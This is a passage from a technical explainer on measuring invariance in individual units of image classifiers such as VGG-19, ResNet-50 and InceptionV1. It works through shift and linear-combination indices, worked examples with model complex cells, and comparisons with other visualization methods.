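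Cadena and colleagues describe shape detectors as tolerating "local diffeomorphic transformation", a smooth, reversible warping of small parts of the image. This is only partly accurate, because warping can enlarge a circle but cannot turn a light outline into a dark one.

### From six images to a testable claim

*Feature Visualization* changed its description of one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, after generating a more diverse set of images. A single optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Adding a diversity term produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, and the description became "mostly fur texture". Photographs that activate the unit broadly supported the new description. One of them showed a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

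The photographs matter because they were not among the images that suggested the description. Six images are rarely enough to establish a description, since they usually differ in several ways at once. If position, angle and background color all change from one grid image to the next, no pair shows the effect of angle alone. To isolate that effect, one has to rotate the grid in a single image and keep everything else the same.

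Features that stay the same across the images also need testing. The grid spacing, for example, may be constant because of the image prior or the preceding layer rather than the unit's selectivity. Changing the spacing and measuring the activation would show whether the unit is selective for it. Cadena and colleagues note that an earlier method by Goodfellow and others could measure a unit's tolerance to known transformations, such as shifting, rotating and scaling, but could not discover unknown ones. A diverse set of images can suggest which transformations to test, and controlled changes to one image can then measure the unit's tolerance to them.

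Six circles of different sizes also do not show that the unit responds to every size in between. *Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds in visual cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues) describes finite sets of stimuli as isolated measurements from a continuous manifold, a connected space of images that a neuron treats alike. Cadena and colleagues propose two numbers that partly address this problem, because both measure the unit's response to new images.

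### The shift index

The shift index measures how well a unit responds to a texture regardless of which part of the texture falls inside its receptive field. The calculation has five steps.

1. Start with an image twice as large as the unit's receptive field. For a 24-pixel field, this is 48 pixels wide.
2. Take every possible crop that is the size of the receptive field. Moving one pixel at a time gives 25 × 25 = 625 crops.
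3. Multiply each crop by a soft round mask, exp(−(r/σ)⁴), where r is the distance from the crop's center and σ is about 0.4 times the width of the field. The mask keeps 86% of the contrast halfway from the center to a side, and 9% at the middle of the side.
4. Change the large image by gradient ascent to raise the unit's average activation over all the masked crops.
5. Divide the final average by the average activation of the unit's diverse set.

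The result is

shift index = (average activation for the crops) / (average activation for the diverse set).

A unit whose response doesn't depend on position should score close to 1. The lowest scores are harder to interpret, because even a unit with no tolerance scores above zero. For the simple cell from the earlier sections, a natural choice of texture is a field of stripes with the right width and angle. The crops then cover all phases about equally, and the average of max(0, cos φ) around the circle is 1/π, or 32% of the maximum. The simple cell's diverse set at λ = 2.56 averages 97%, so its shift index is 0.33. The pool of four filters averages 90% over all phases and 91% over its six evenly spaced images, so its index is 0.99.

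The shift index does not test rotation, because every crop is a shifted view of the same texture. A score near 1 for the grid unit would support the claim about where the lines fall but not the claim about their angle. To test the claim about angle, one could rotate the finished texture and measure the crops again.

A unit can also score low for reasons unrelated to shifts. Suppose a complex cell is perfectly invariant to phase but responds only to a small area in the middle of its receptive field. Its diverse images can put all their contrast in that area, whereas a texture must spread its contrast over the whole crop. At equal norm, the crops therefore activate the cell less, even though shifting them makes no difference. The round mask reduces this problem, but its size isn't adjusted for each unit.

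Ding and colleagues adapted the test to neurons in mouse visual cortex and cut each crop with a mask fitted to the neuron's best image, which removes most of the area outside the pattern. In recordings from neurons they had selected because their image sets varied widely, crops from these textures still produced only 31% of the response to the diverse images. A widely varied image set therefore does not guarantee that a unit tolerates shifts across its whole receptive field, and many of these neurons seem to tolerate shifts in only one part of it.

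### How a whole-channel image can hide a shape

The large image used for the shift index is close to a whole-channel image. In conv3_1, the channel differs mainly by sampling fewer positions. Two earlier pooling steps each halved the resolution, so neighboring units in the channel respond to patches offset by 4 pixels.

The unit with a circle and rays, described earlier, came to look like an edge detector because neighboring crops need circles that would overlap. Crops 4 pixels apart need circles 4 pixels apart, so the search instead finds fragments that many crops can use, such as short stretches of edge.

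A grid unit doesn't have this problem, since one grid can satisfy every crop. Whole-channel images are therefore biased toward texture descriptions, which may affect the dog-fur example. If those images came from the channel objective, like most in *Feature Visualization*, they would have tended to look like a texture even if individual units required a particular arrangement of parts. The photographs are better evidence here than the synthesized images.

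### The linear combination index

The shift index gives all shape units a low score and does not measure what they do tolerate. For this, Cadena and colleagues average pairs of images from the diverse set. Six images form 15 pairs. They average each pair pixel by pixel, rescale the result to the norm of the original images, and measure the unit's activation. Then

linear combination index = (average activation for the 15 averaged images) / (average activation for the diverse set).

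There is no general reason why the average of two good images should be a good image. Complex cells are a special case because the average of two striped patches with the same orientation and stripe width is another such patch:

½ [cos(θ + φ₁) + cos(θ + φ₂)] = cos((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) · cos(θ + (φ₁ + φ₂)/2).

The averaged patch has a phase midway between φ₁ and φ₂, and its contrast is the original contrast times the cosine of half the phase difference. It keeps 87% of the contrast when the phases are 60° apart and 50% when they are 120° apart. Rescaling restores the lost contrast. Without rescaling, an energy model with six evenly spaced phases would score only 0.40, because its response depends on the square of the contrast.

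Rescaling fails if the phases are 180° apart, because the light bars of one patch cancel the dark bars of the other and the average is blank. Six evenly spaced phases contain three such pairs. If these pairs count as zero and the other 12 averages work as well as the original images, the index is 12/15, or 0.80. An actual search is unlikely to produce exactly opposite phases, so the average usually contains something to rescale. This may be a faint striped patch, which works well at full contrast, or mostly leftover differences unrelated to the stripes, which rescaling amplifies until they dominate the image.

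Cadena and colleagues say that a complex cell would score high on both indices. This is broadly right, but the linear combination index can fall to 0.80 for a perfectly phase-invariant cell. Using seven images instead of six would avoid this, because no two of seven evenly spaced phases are opposite.

Averaging works less well for grid images. If two grids with the same angle are half a spacing apart, their average has twice as many lines at half the contrast. This changes the rough spacing of the lines, one of the properties the unit from feature map 13 is selective for. Averaging two grids at different angles produces a tangle of faint lines. Cadena and colleagues found that averaging spoils the patterns of texture units and substantially lowers their activation.

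A moderately high score can also occur without any special tolerance for mixtures. If two images are unrelated, meaning their pixel patterns are perpendicular, each keeps 71% of its contrast in the rescaled average. A unit that responds only to the stronger of the two patterns, in proportion to its contrast, would therefore still give 71% of its full response to the average.

### A corner built from two complex cells

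Cadena and colleagues use a model unit that detects a top-left corner to explain why averaging would work for a shape such as a circle. The unit combines two complex cells, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge, each at a fixed place. The horizontal edge can move slightly up or down, and the vertical edge can independently move slightly left or right. Detecting a circle would take more of these cells, arranged along its outline.

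Cadena and colleagues claim that any linear combination of the corner unit's images also activates the unit strongly. In their figure, the average activation is 1.00 for both the original images and the combinations. Whether the claim holds in general depends on how the unit combines its two complex cells.

If each edge has contrast 1 in the original images, the squared contrasts add up to 2. Averaging two images with the same horizontal edge and with vertical edges 120° apart in phase leaves the horizontal edge at 1 and reduces the vertical edge to 0.5. Rescaling the average so that the squared contrasts again add up to 2 multiplies both by 1.26, which gives 1.26 and 0.63. The table shows the responses to this image and to an image with all its contrast in one edge, as percentages of the response to the original corner.

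| How the unit combines the two edges | Average with vertical edges 120° apart | One edge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the squared contrasts | 100% | 100% |
| Adds the contrasts | 95% | 71% |
| Adds the contrasts and subtracts a threshold | 82% | 0% |
| Multiplies the contrasts | 80% | 0% |
| Multiplies the squared contrasts | 64% | 0% |

The third row uses the smallest threshold at which one edge alone does not activate the unit. This version is the closest to an ordinary network unit, which sums its inputs and a constant, then rectifies the total.

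If the unit adds the squared contrasts that two energy models produce, the claim holds for every average that isn't blank. But the unit then responds to a single strong edge as well as to a corner, so "corner detector" is a poor description. If the unit instead requires both edges, an average that weakens one edge more than the other reduces the response. The worst case is averaging two images with the same horizontal edge and opposite vertical edges, because the vertical edges cancel and leave only the horizontal one.

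For a unit that multiplies the two contrasts, the index also depends on which diverse set the search finds. One possible set pairs each of the horizontal phases 0°, 120° and 240° with an equal vertical phase in one image and the opposite vertical phase in another. Another set contains all four combinations of 0° and 180°, plus an image with both phases at 90° and one with both at 270°. The smallest pixel distance between images is the same in both sets, and all 12 images activate the unit fully. With blank averages counted as zero, the index is 0.75 for the first set and 0.53 for the second. Averaging the index over several runs of the search would make it less dependent on chance.

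The corner unit also illustrates the problem with whole-channel images. If the unit adds the squared contrasts, horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and a plaid of both all produce the same average activation over the crops, although none of them contains an isolated corner. If each edge occupies a quarter of the patch and the crops have the same norm as the diverse images, only a quarter of the squared contrast is useful, and the shift index is 0.25.

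### Why a unit with no invariance can look like a shape unit

The main weakness of the linear combination index is that a unit can score high just because its diverse images are nearly identical. The average of two identical images is the same image, so any unit, even the grid unit, would score exactly 1 if its six images were identical.

The clearest case is a simple cell, whose images at λ = 2.56 are only about 9° apart in phase. Averaging two images on opposite sides of the best phase produces one closer to it, so the averages activate the cell slightly more than the originals do, and the index is 1.02. The cell also has a low shift index, because moving the stripes changes their phase. One would expect both values from a shape unit, although the simple cell tolerates almost no variation.

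| Unit | Spread of the diverse set | Shift index | Linear combination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | Very small, about 9° | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Complex cell (pool of four filters) | All phases, 60° apart | 0.99 | 0.80, or about 1 without blank pairs |
| Texture unit | Large | Near 1 | Low |
| Shape unit | Large, but within a fixed form | Low | High, but 0.53 to 0.75 for a corner that requires both edges |

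The scores for the two cells and the corner come from the worked examples, and the other entries are expectations based on the descriptions of the units. The table shows that the linear combination index is informative only alongside a measure of how different the images are. A score of 0.9 is evidence of real tolerance if the six circles are clearly different, but any unit would score close to that if the circles were hard to tell apart.

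This also makes comparisons between networks risky. If the units in one network have less varied image sets, their linear combination indices will tend to be higher for that reason alone. Raising the activation threshold has a similar effect within a network, since a higher threshold usually selects more similar images.

A better comparison needs a scale on which a simple cell counts as zero. Ding and colleagues built one for their mouse neurons. They generated diverse sets for simulated simple and complex cells without noise and measured the average pixel distance between the images in each set. A neuron whose images have an average distance d then gets the score

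diversity index = (d − d_simple) / (d_complex − d_simple).

A simple cell scores 0 and a complex cell scores 1. Setting the simple cell's score to 0 subtracts the small variation that the activation threshold allows even for a cell that only takes a weighted sum. A neuron scores above 1 if its images vary more than a complex cell's, and below 0 if they vary less than a simple cell's.

Pixel distance is also the right measure to report with the linear combination index, because the index averages pixels, while the search by Cadena and colleagues measures distance in the preceding layer. If that layer responds strongly to small pixel differences, two images can be far apart in it and still look almost the same. Their average then looks almost the same too, so the index is high even though the recorded diversity is large.

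Ding and colleagues also weighed both activation and diversity when choosing between sets of texture crops. They used the harmonic mean, 2rd/(r + d), where r is the average activation and d the average distance, each divided by its highest value among the candidate sets. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a set with excellent activation but almost no variety scores poorly. The linear combination index and the diversity index could be combined in the same way, which would give a simple cell a score of about 0 instead of 1.02. But the combined score would not show which of the two indices was low.

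Plotting each of the 15 pairs as a separate point keeps that information. One axis shows the pixel distance between the two images, and the other shows the unit's activation for their average. For a simple cell, all the points lie at small distances. For a texture unit, activation should fall as the distance grows. A shape unit should have pairs that are far apart but whose average still activates it strongly.

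## What the method found in VGG-19, ResNet-50 and other networks

Cadena and colleagues ran the search on seven layers of VGG-19, from conv1_2, where receptive fields are 5 pixels wide, to conv3_4, where they are 48 pixels wide. They had reason to expect phase invariance in the third group of layers because they had previously found that the layers around conv3_1 were the best in the network at predicting the activity of neurons in monkey primary visual cortex, including many complex cells. Previous studies of networks had mostly looked at higher layers and found little invariance in the early ones.

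### What training adds in VGG-19

In conv3_1, which has 256 channels, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images for every unit and raised it up to 100-fold for some, while average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. The 100-fold cases are probably rare, because the published histogram of these ratios ends at 25. A network with the same architecture but random weights allowed much less variation, in conv3_1 and in the other six layers. Cadena and colleagues concluded that units acquire their tolerance to variation in training.

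The conclusion depends on how Cadena and colleagues made the two networks comparable. Random weights produce activations on a different scale, so raw distances mean little. They therefore divided each unit's activations and distances by their values at λ = 0. The resulting ratio measures how much variety the diversity term adds beyond what random starts produce, not how much variation the unit tolerates.

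The model cells show how much these two quantities can differ. In the energy model, each of six random starts keeps its random phase, and the two closest phases are on average 10° apart. The diversity term spreads them to 60° apart, a ratio of about 6. A simple cell's random starts all converge toward the same phase. If they stop when the closest two are 1° apart, the set at λ = 2.56, with gaps of about 9°, has a ratio of 9. The simple cell would then have the higher ratio, even though it tolerates almost no change in phase and the energy model ignores phase completely.

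A two-fold increase is therefore weak evidence that every unit in conv3_1 has a meaningful invariance. The random network's low ratios are also ambiguous. Its units may tolerate little variation, or different random starts may already produce very different images, leaving the diversity term little to add. Comparing pixel distances in the two networks would distinguish these explanations, because their images have the same fixed norm.

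If the difference is real, it shows that VGG-19's layout is not enough to produce the tolerance, but not which part of training matters. A network trained on photographs without object labels might develop the same units.

The architecture may still contribute through max pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest of several neighboring outputs of a channel. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) analyzes networks whose first-layer filters resemble Gabor patches, as they usually do after training on photographs. It proves that under certain conditions the pooled output approximates the square root of the response in the energy model, so small shifts hardly change it. The conditions depend on the width and orientation of the filters' stripes. For example, if pooling takes the strongest of three outputs in a row, spaced a third of a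 period apart, the result is at least 50% of its maximum at every phase. If they are a whole period apart, all three outputs are equal and pooling does not reduce sensitivity to phase. This may be why architecture and training both matter, since a random network has the same pooling steps but its filters have no definite stripe width.

### How the two indices vary across layers

In many of VGG-19's layers, and most clearly in the conv3 group, units with a high shift index tend to have a low linear combination index, and vice versa. The definitions don't require this, since a complex cell can score high on both. Cadena and colleagues see this pattern as support for their spectrum from texture detectors to shape detectors.

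The same anticorrelation could appear in a layer without shape detectors. Simple cells also have a low shift index and a high linear combination index, so a layer containing only grid-like texture units and units resembling simple cells would produce it. The circle unit in conv3_1 is different from a simple cell, since its circles clearly differ in size and color. Determining how many of the other high-scoring units resemble the circle unit requires examining their image sets, because the two indices are not enough to tell.

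Shift invariance also tends to fall with depth, for example within the conv3 group, although people usually expect tolerance to grow from layer to layer. One explanation is that later units respond to larger and more specific arrangements, which have to sit in a particular place. Some of the decline could also come from the measurement, because the test gets harder in later layers. The texture has to work in 2,401 crops at conv3_4, compared with 625 at conv3_1, and a unit that uses only part of its field loses more contrast in larger crops. Sliding each unit's own images by a fixed number of pixels in every layer would be a fairer comparison.

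### Fewer phase-invariant units in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 consists of blocks. Each block passes its input through three convolutions, adds the result to the original input, and rectifies the sum. The path that carries the input around the convolutions is the skip connection. Cadena and colleagues studied the first four blocks, conv2_1 to conv3_1. (In VGG-19 the name conv3_1 refers to a single layer, while here it refers to a block.)

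Cadena and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off between activation and diversity, but the images at the 90% threshold were on average less varied than in VGG-19. Almost no units were phase-invariant. Almost none had an optimized texture whose crops looked like the unit's diverse images, and the shift indices were lower overall. However, averages of pairs of images looked much like the originals and activated the units strongly, which Cadena and colleagues considered a sign of strong tolerance to local changes.

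The low shift indices are the most reliable of these results. The activation threshold keeps the denominator of the index between 90% and 100% of the maximum, so differences in how varied the images are can change the index by only about a tenth. The high linear combination indices are much less reliable, because ResNet-50's less varied images would raise them anyway. The comparison of diversity is also uncertain, because distances in different layers have different scales.

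The skip connections in ResNet-50 may explain its missing phase invariance, but so may other differences between the two networks. ResNet-50 is deeper, rescales its activations during training, and starts with filters 7 pixels wide instead of 3. It also has one max-pooling step before these blocks, while VGG-19 has two before conv3_1. The result of Leterme and colleagues makes pooling a serious candidate. Isolating the effect of the skip connections would require training the same network with and without them and computing the shift index for both.

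The nominal size of the receptive field explains little, because the ranges in the two networks largely overlap. In VGG-19, it grows from 24 to 48 pixels across the conv3 group. In ResNet-50, it is 19, 27 and 35 pixels in the first three blocks and 43 or 51 in the fourth, depending on the version. But a unit at the end of ResNet-50's third block also receives signals that have bypassed one or more blocks and depend on only 11, 19 or 27 pixels. If those signals dominate, the unit mostly uses the middle of its field, which would lower its shift index even if it ignored phase.

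The result may also depend on whether one reads the unit before or after the block adds its skip connection. Cadena and colleagues name their layers by block, which suggests that they read units after the addition. Suppose the convolutions compute the pool of four filters from the first section, whose weakest phases give 71% of its maximum, and the skip connection adds a simple cell that prefers phase 0°. The sum drops to 45% of its maximum at its weakest phases, so the unit would look fairly tolerant before the addition but not after it.

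A layer with no phase-invariant units could still contain phase-invariant information, because the next layer could pool several of its phase-sensitive units, as a complex cell does. Cadena and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe the difference as one in the "canonical directions", meaning single units rather than combinations of units.

### Does phase invariance explain why VGG is good at style transfer?

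Style transfer repaints one image in the style of another, for example a photograph in the style of a painting. The usual method searches for an image that matches the photograph's activations in one layer of a classifier and the painting's Gram matrices in several layers. A Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels i and j,

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ,

where Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. Practitioners had noticed that VGG networks give better results than newer classifiers. Cadena and colleagues conjectured that the difference in shift invariance could be the reason.

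A Gram matrix already discards position by summing over all positions. If a striped texture slides across an image, the squared outputs of a single Gabor filter still add up to nearly the same total. This sum behaves like the energy model even though every unit in it is a simple cell, so it is unclear what phase-invariant units would contribute.

Later experiments are more direct evidence against the conjecture. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, report that a VGG network with random weights performs comparably to a trained one. Cadena and colleagues found far less invariance with random weights. If both findings hold, learned invariance cannot be the main reason for VGG's success.

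Wang and colleagues also attributed the problem to skip connections, but for a different reason. When they removed all skip connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, its results came much closer to those of a VGG with random weights. Making its filter sizes, pooling and other features more like VGG's brought a small further improvement. When they put the skip connections back, the gains disappeared.

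Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the activations. A skip connection carries only non-negative values, so a strong activation can keep growing from block to block unless the convolutions cancel it. In deeper layers, a few very large values then dominate the Gram matrices, and the search reproduces only a few of the style image's patterns. Wang and colleagues measured this dominance with normalized entropy, which is 1 when all activations are equal and close to 0 when one of them dominates. Entropy fell with depth in the networks with skip connections and stayed fairly constant in the ones without.

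They then passed the activations through a softmax before comparing the images. The softmax turns the activations into positive values that add up to 1, which evens out the peaks. For each comparison, they asked 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two results looked more like the style image.

| Network with smoothing | Preferred to the same network without smoothing: trained | Random weights | Preferred to VGG-19 without smoothing: trained | Random weights |
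|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 84% | 67% | 77% |
| Inception-v3 | 65% | 89% | 65% | 81% |
| Wide ResNet | 68% | 95% | 63% | 75% |
| VGG-19 | 52% | 56% | – | – |

Smoothing changes how images are compared but leaves the invariances of the network's units unchanged. With smoothing, a trained ResNet-50 went from clearly worse than VGG-19 to preferred over it, so phase-invariant units are evidently not necessary for good style transfer. The peaks are also unlikely to explain why ResNet-50 has so few of these units, because the peaks build up in deeper layers and Cadena and colleagues looked only at the first four blocks.

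Skip connections do not always ruin style transfer either. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The adversarially trained network did far better and came close to VGG-19, with somewhat more noise. Nakano chose each network's best output by eye after a small search over settings, so the comparison is more illustrative than quantitative.

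Nakano did not think that robustness fully explained VGG's advantage, because VGG networks are only slightly more robust than ResNets, and AlexNet, an older classifier with a reputation for poor style transfer, is more robust than VGG. In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues reported that style transfer does work with AlexNet's early layers. They also measured the robustness of each layer by dividing the largest change that a tiny alteration of an image can cause in the layer's output by the typical difference between its outputs for two images. By this measure, the first layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and more robust layers gave better style transfer.

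This suggests that the stability of early layers matters, so a weaker, related form of the conjecture may still hold. But the measure concerns how a whole layer responds to the worst tiny change to an image, which is a different kind of stability from one unit's phase invariance under large changes.

### Families of early units in InceptionV1

In 2018, Cadena and colleagues knew of no earlier report of phase invariance in single units of a convolutional network. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in a third network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), using a different method. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, they sorted the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families by hand, after looking at feature visualizations, photographs that activate each unit, and the weights between layers.

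One family of second-layer units, called "complex Gabor" units, detects edges at a certain angle but is relatively insensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is dark. This insensitivity comes from the units' weights. First-layer Gabor filters almost always come in pairs that are negatives of each other, and a complex Gabor unit takes positive input from both members of a pair, along with other filters of similar orientation. This is essentially the pool of rectified filters that Hubel and Wiesel proposed. Because the second layer has only one weight for each input channel, it has to combine different filters at the same position rather than the same filter at different positions.

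The learned weights are good evidence because they do not depend on a diversity weight, an image prior or an activation threshold. However, Olah and colleagues do not quantify how much activation drops between phases. They also call the families ad hoc, and they studied some units in great depth but spent only a few minutes on many others.

Their families do not fit neatly on a spectrum from texture to shape. The clearest exception is a group of fifteen units in the fourth layer, mixed3a, that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes in detail. Each unit responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and smooth, coarse patterns on the other, such as where a sharp object meets a blurred background. Diverse sets of images for one such unit kept this contrast while other details varied. The researchers also made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse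 pattern on the other, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

The weights again explain the result. The units take their input from two clusters of earlier units, one for fine and one for coarse patterns, and each cluster's combined response depends little on the pattern's orientation. A high-low frequency detector therefore still responds when the texture on each side changes in many ways, like a texture unit, but only if the boundary is in a certain place and at a certain angle, like a shape unit. Its shift index should be low despite its tolerance to texture changes.

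*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a variant of ResNet-50, all at about 30% of the network's depth. In ResNetV2-50, they are in the output of a convolution inside a block, before the addition. Units in a network with skip connections therefore seem to have some tolerance for the details of a texture. This is a good reason to repeat Cadena and colleagues' ResNet-50 test inside the blocks, though it does not contradict their result, since they used a different version of the network and tested for something else.

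### Newer networks

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the phase test on single units in early layers, either in convolutional networks or in vision transformers. The closest studies are *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), which is about tolerance to size in a smaller residual network, and work by Tausani and colleagues, who mostly studied the output units of ResNet-50. They also tested units in its middle and late layers and in other networks, including VGG-16 and vision transformers. For the output units, making images differ in their pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while making them differ in a middle layer's activations mainly changed texture.

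The convolutional results are a poor guide to vision transformers. In a standard vision transformer, the first layer applies the same weights to non-overlapping patches, often 16 pixels wide. Shifting a pattern by a whole patch gives the neighboring patch the same input, but shifting it by 4 pixels changes the input to every patch it touches. Because there is no max pooling, any tolerance to small shifts would have to come from the learned weights.

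## Other ways to collect varied images for a unit

Most methods for finding several images that activate a unit rely on photographs, random starts or an image generator for variety, rather than requiring the images to differ. Cadena and colleagues argue that such methods underestimate how much variation even low-level units tolerate. But their published comparison covers only random starts, so readers have to judge the other methods by how they work.

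### Photographs from a dataset

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the patches that activate the unit most. It needs no optimizer, image prior or diversity weight. It can also show patches at any level of activation, an advantage that *Feature Visualization* points out.

A few patches from photographs can be enough to reveal a single tolerance, such as tolerance to phase. A simple cell responds only to phases within half a circle. Suppose a unit instead ignores phase completely, and the patches that activate it most have random phases. The chance that n random phases all fit within half a circle is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 3.5% for nine patches, so nine patches would nearly always show that the unit is not a simple cell.

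Photographs can also reveal an imperfect invariance because their contrast varies. In the uneven pool of four filters from the first section, the weakest phases give 67% of the maximum response. A patch at one of these phases with 1.5 times the contrast therefore ranks as high as a patch at the best phase.

Interpreting the photographs is harder. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where it is unclear whether the bird or the branch matters. Small patches have the same problem, since the patches that most strongly activate a short-edge unit will mostly show long contours. Nguyen and colleagues add that the usual nine top images may show only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit, and that a collection may not contain the most informative images.

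### Different starting points for the search

Random restarts need only the network and an optimizer, but they find local maxima of a unit's activation and miss the paths of high activation that connect them. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) tried to reach more of these maxima by choosing the starting images. The procedure for a unit in a convolutional layer is as follows.

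1. From 50,000 photographs, take the 1,000 patches that activate the unit most.
2. For each patch, record the activations of all channels in the unit's own layer at the unit's position.
3. Place the patches on a two-dimensional map where patches with similar activations lie close together, and divide the map into clusters.
4. Average the 15 patches nearest the center of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each average.

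Applied to CaffeNet, a variant of the older classifier AlexNet, this method produced images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups, for a bell pepper output unit. The images for units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, and those for units in the third layer differed slightly in rotation, pose and color.

These results seem to conflict with the varied images that Cadena and colleagues found in VGG-19. Units in AlexNet's second layer cover 51 pixels, slightly more than any of the VGG-19 units, so receptive field size does not explain the difference. The two networks may have learned different features, but there are also reasons to doubt that the method could have found phase invariance.

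One problem is the averaging step. If the units in a layer respond the same way regardless of phase, their activations cannot be used to separate patches by phase, so each cluster contains a mixture of phases. The average of 15 striped patches with random phases typically has only 1/√15, or 26%, of their contrast. The starting image therefore contains little of the variation the method is supposed to preserve, and the problem is worst in the layers with the most phase invariance.

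Nothing in Nguyen and colleagues' method prevents searches with different starting points from ending at similar images. For one unit in a late layer, they started from average images that resembled a white photocopier and a truck, and both searches ended in a yellow dog. In preliminary experiments, they penalized images whose late-layer activations moved away from those of the starting average, but this did not improve the results. They also had to set the number of clusters by hand, and they describe finding the true number as an open problem.

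### Sampling from an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a method that searches for the best code h instead of the best pixels:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)].

Here G(h) is the generated image, a is the unit's activation, and R penalizes unusual codes. The images look much more natural than those from a pixel search, but the survey reports that they vary little and resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most.

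A later version adds random noise at every step. Written for pixels, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∇log p(y | xₜ) + ε₂ ∇log p(xₜ) + noise,

where p(y | x) measures how strongly the image activates the target unit relative to the others in its layer, and p(x) is the image's probability under a model of photographs. Without the noise, the search would stop at a peak. With it, the image keeps moving and visits other images roughly in proportion to their combined probability. This should help with an imperfect complex cell, because the noise can push the stripes along a ridge that slopes only slightly.

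Unlike a diverse search, however, sampling aims to produce typical images, so it can hide a unit's tolerance for unusual ones, as the image prior can in a diverse search. The comparison with other units also causes a problem in early layers, where many channels respond strongly to similar edges. It steers the sampler away from images that fully activate the target unit if they also activate several neighbors, which makes the unit look more selective than it is.

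### Testing transformations chosen in advance

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) started by choosing a transformation, such as a shift or rotation, and then measured how invariant each unit's response was to it.

For each unit, they set a threshold that about 1% of random stimuli exceed, and they counted the unit as firing above it. They then took stimuli that activated the unit nearly as much as possible, applied the transformation by various amounts, and computed

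invariance score = (share of transformed stimuli that make the unit fire) / (share of random stimuli that make it fire).

Dividing by the second share prevents a unit from scoring high just because it is always active. With the threshold at 1%, the highest possible score is 100.

The tests used striped patterns with different phases and orientations, and videos of natural scenes. In the videos, the transformed versions of a patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later, or a twelfth of a second at 60 frames per second. The table gives the scores for a two-layer convolutional network trained on unlabeled photographs.

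| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Orientation of stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Shifts in video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Three-dimensional rotation in video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

A unit can have a phase score of 95.3 even if its activation falls well below its peak, because the threshold can be quite low. For the mouse neurons that Ding and colleagues studied, for example, a threshold that 1% of photograph crops exceed would be below 64% of a neuron's maximum.

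The test also works for units that no image search has visualized. But the circle unit in VGG-19 tolerates a swap of light and dark along a curved outline, which a standard list of transformations would probably not include.

### Rewarding differences in texture

*Feature Visualization* does ask for difference, using the Gram matrices introduced earlier for style transfer, whose entries multiply two channels' activations and add up the products over all positions. The diversity term compares these matrices for every pair of images a and b in the set:

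C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖).

Here vec(G) is the entries of the matrix G written as one vector, so each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. The search maximizes C together with activation, and increasing C pushes the cosines down.

Because each entry is a sum over positions, the matrix records which channels are active together, but not where.

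A layer with four positions and two channels, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, is enough to show the effect. The last column gives the straight-line distance between activations, which Cadena and colleagues use in their search.

| Image | Vertical channel | Horizontal channel | Gram matrix | Cosine with A | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one edge of each kind | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | [1 0; 0 1] | 1 | 0 |
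| B: both edges moved | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | [1 0; 0 1] | 1 | 2 |
| C: both edges at one position | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | [1 1; 1 1] | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| D: two vertical edges | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | [2 0; 0 0] | 0.71 | 1.41 |

B differs most from A by distance but is identical to A by cosine, where only C and D count as different. The Gram term therefore rewards a new texture or a new combination of features, but not moving the same features.

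Comparing Gram matrices is a poor way to find phase invariance. If a layer's positions are a quarter of a stripe period apart and cover a full period, sliding the stripes by a quarter of a period only moves each activation to the next position. The Gram matrix stays the same, so the search does not favor images with different phases. If the resulting images all have the same phase, they therefore don't show whether the unit is selective for phase.

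The term also sums over all pairs, so it has the same weakness as an average distance. Suppose six images mix vertical and horizontal edges at separate positions, and the angle between their Gram matrices can range from 0° to 90°. The cosines of the 15 pairs add up to 6 for three purely vertical and three purely horizontal images, and to 10.4 for six evenly spaced mixtures. Minimizing the total therefore favors two groups of near-duplicates.

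The Gram term is more useful for finding out which textures activate a unit, because changes of position would only be a distraction. *Feature Visualization* says that the benefits of different diversity terms are not well understood and that the differences they produce can be unnatural. For example, the images for a unit that responds to balls did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

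### Learning a continuous family of images

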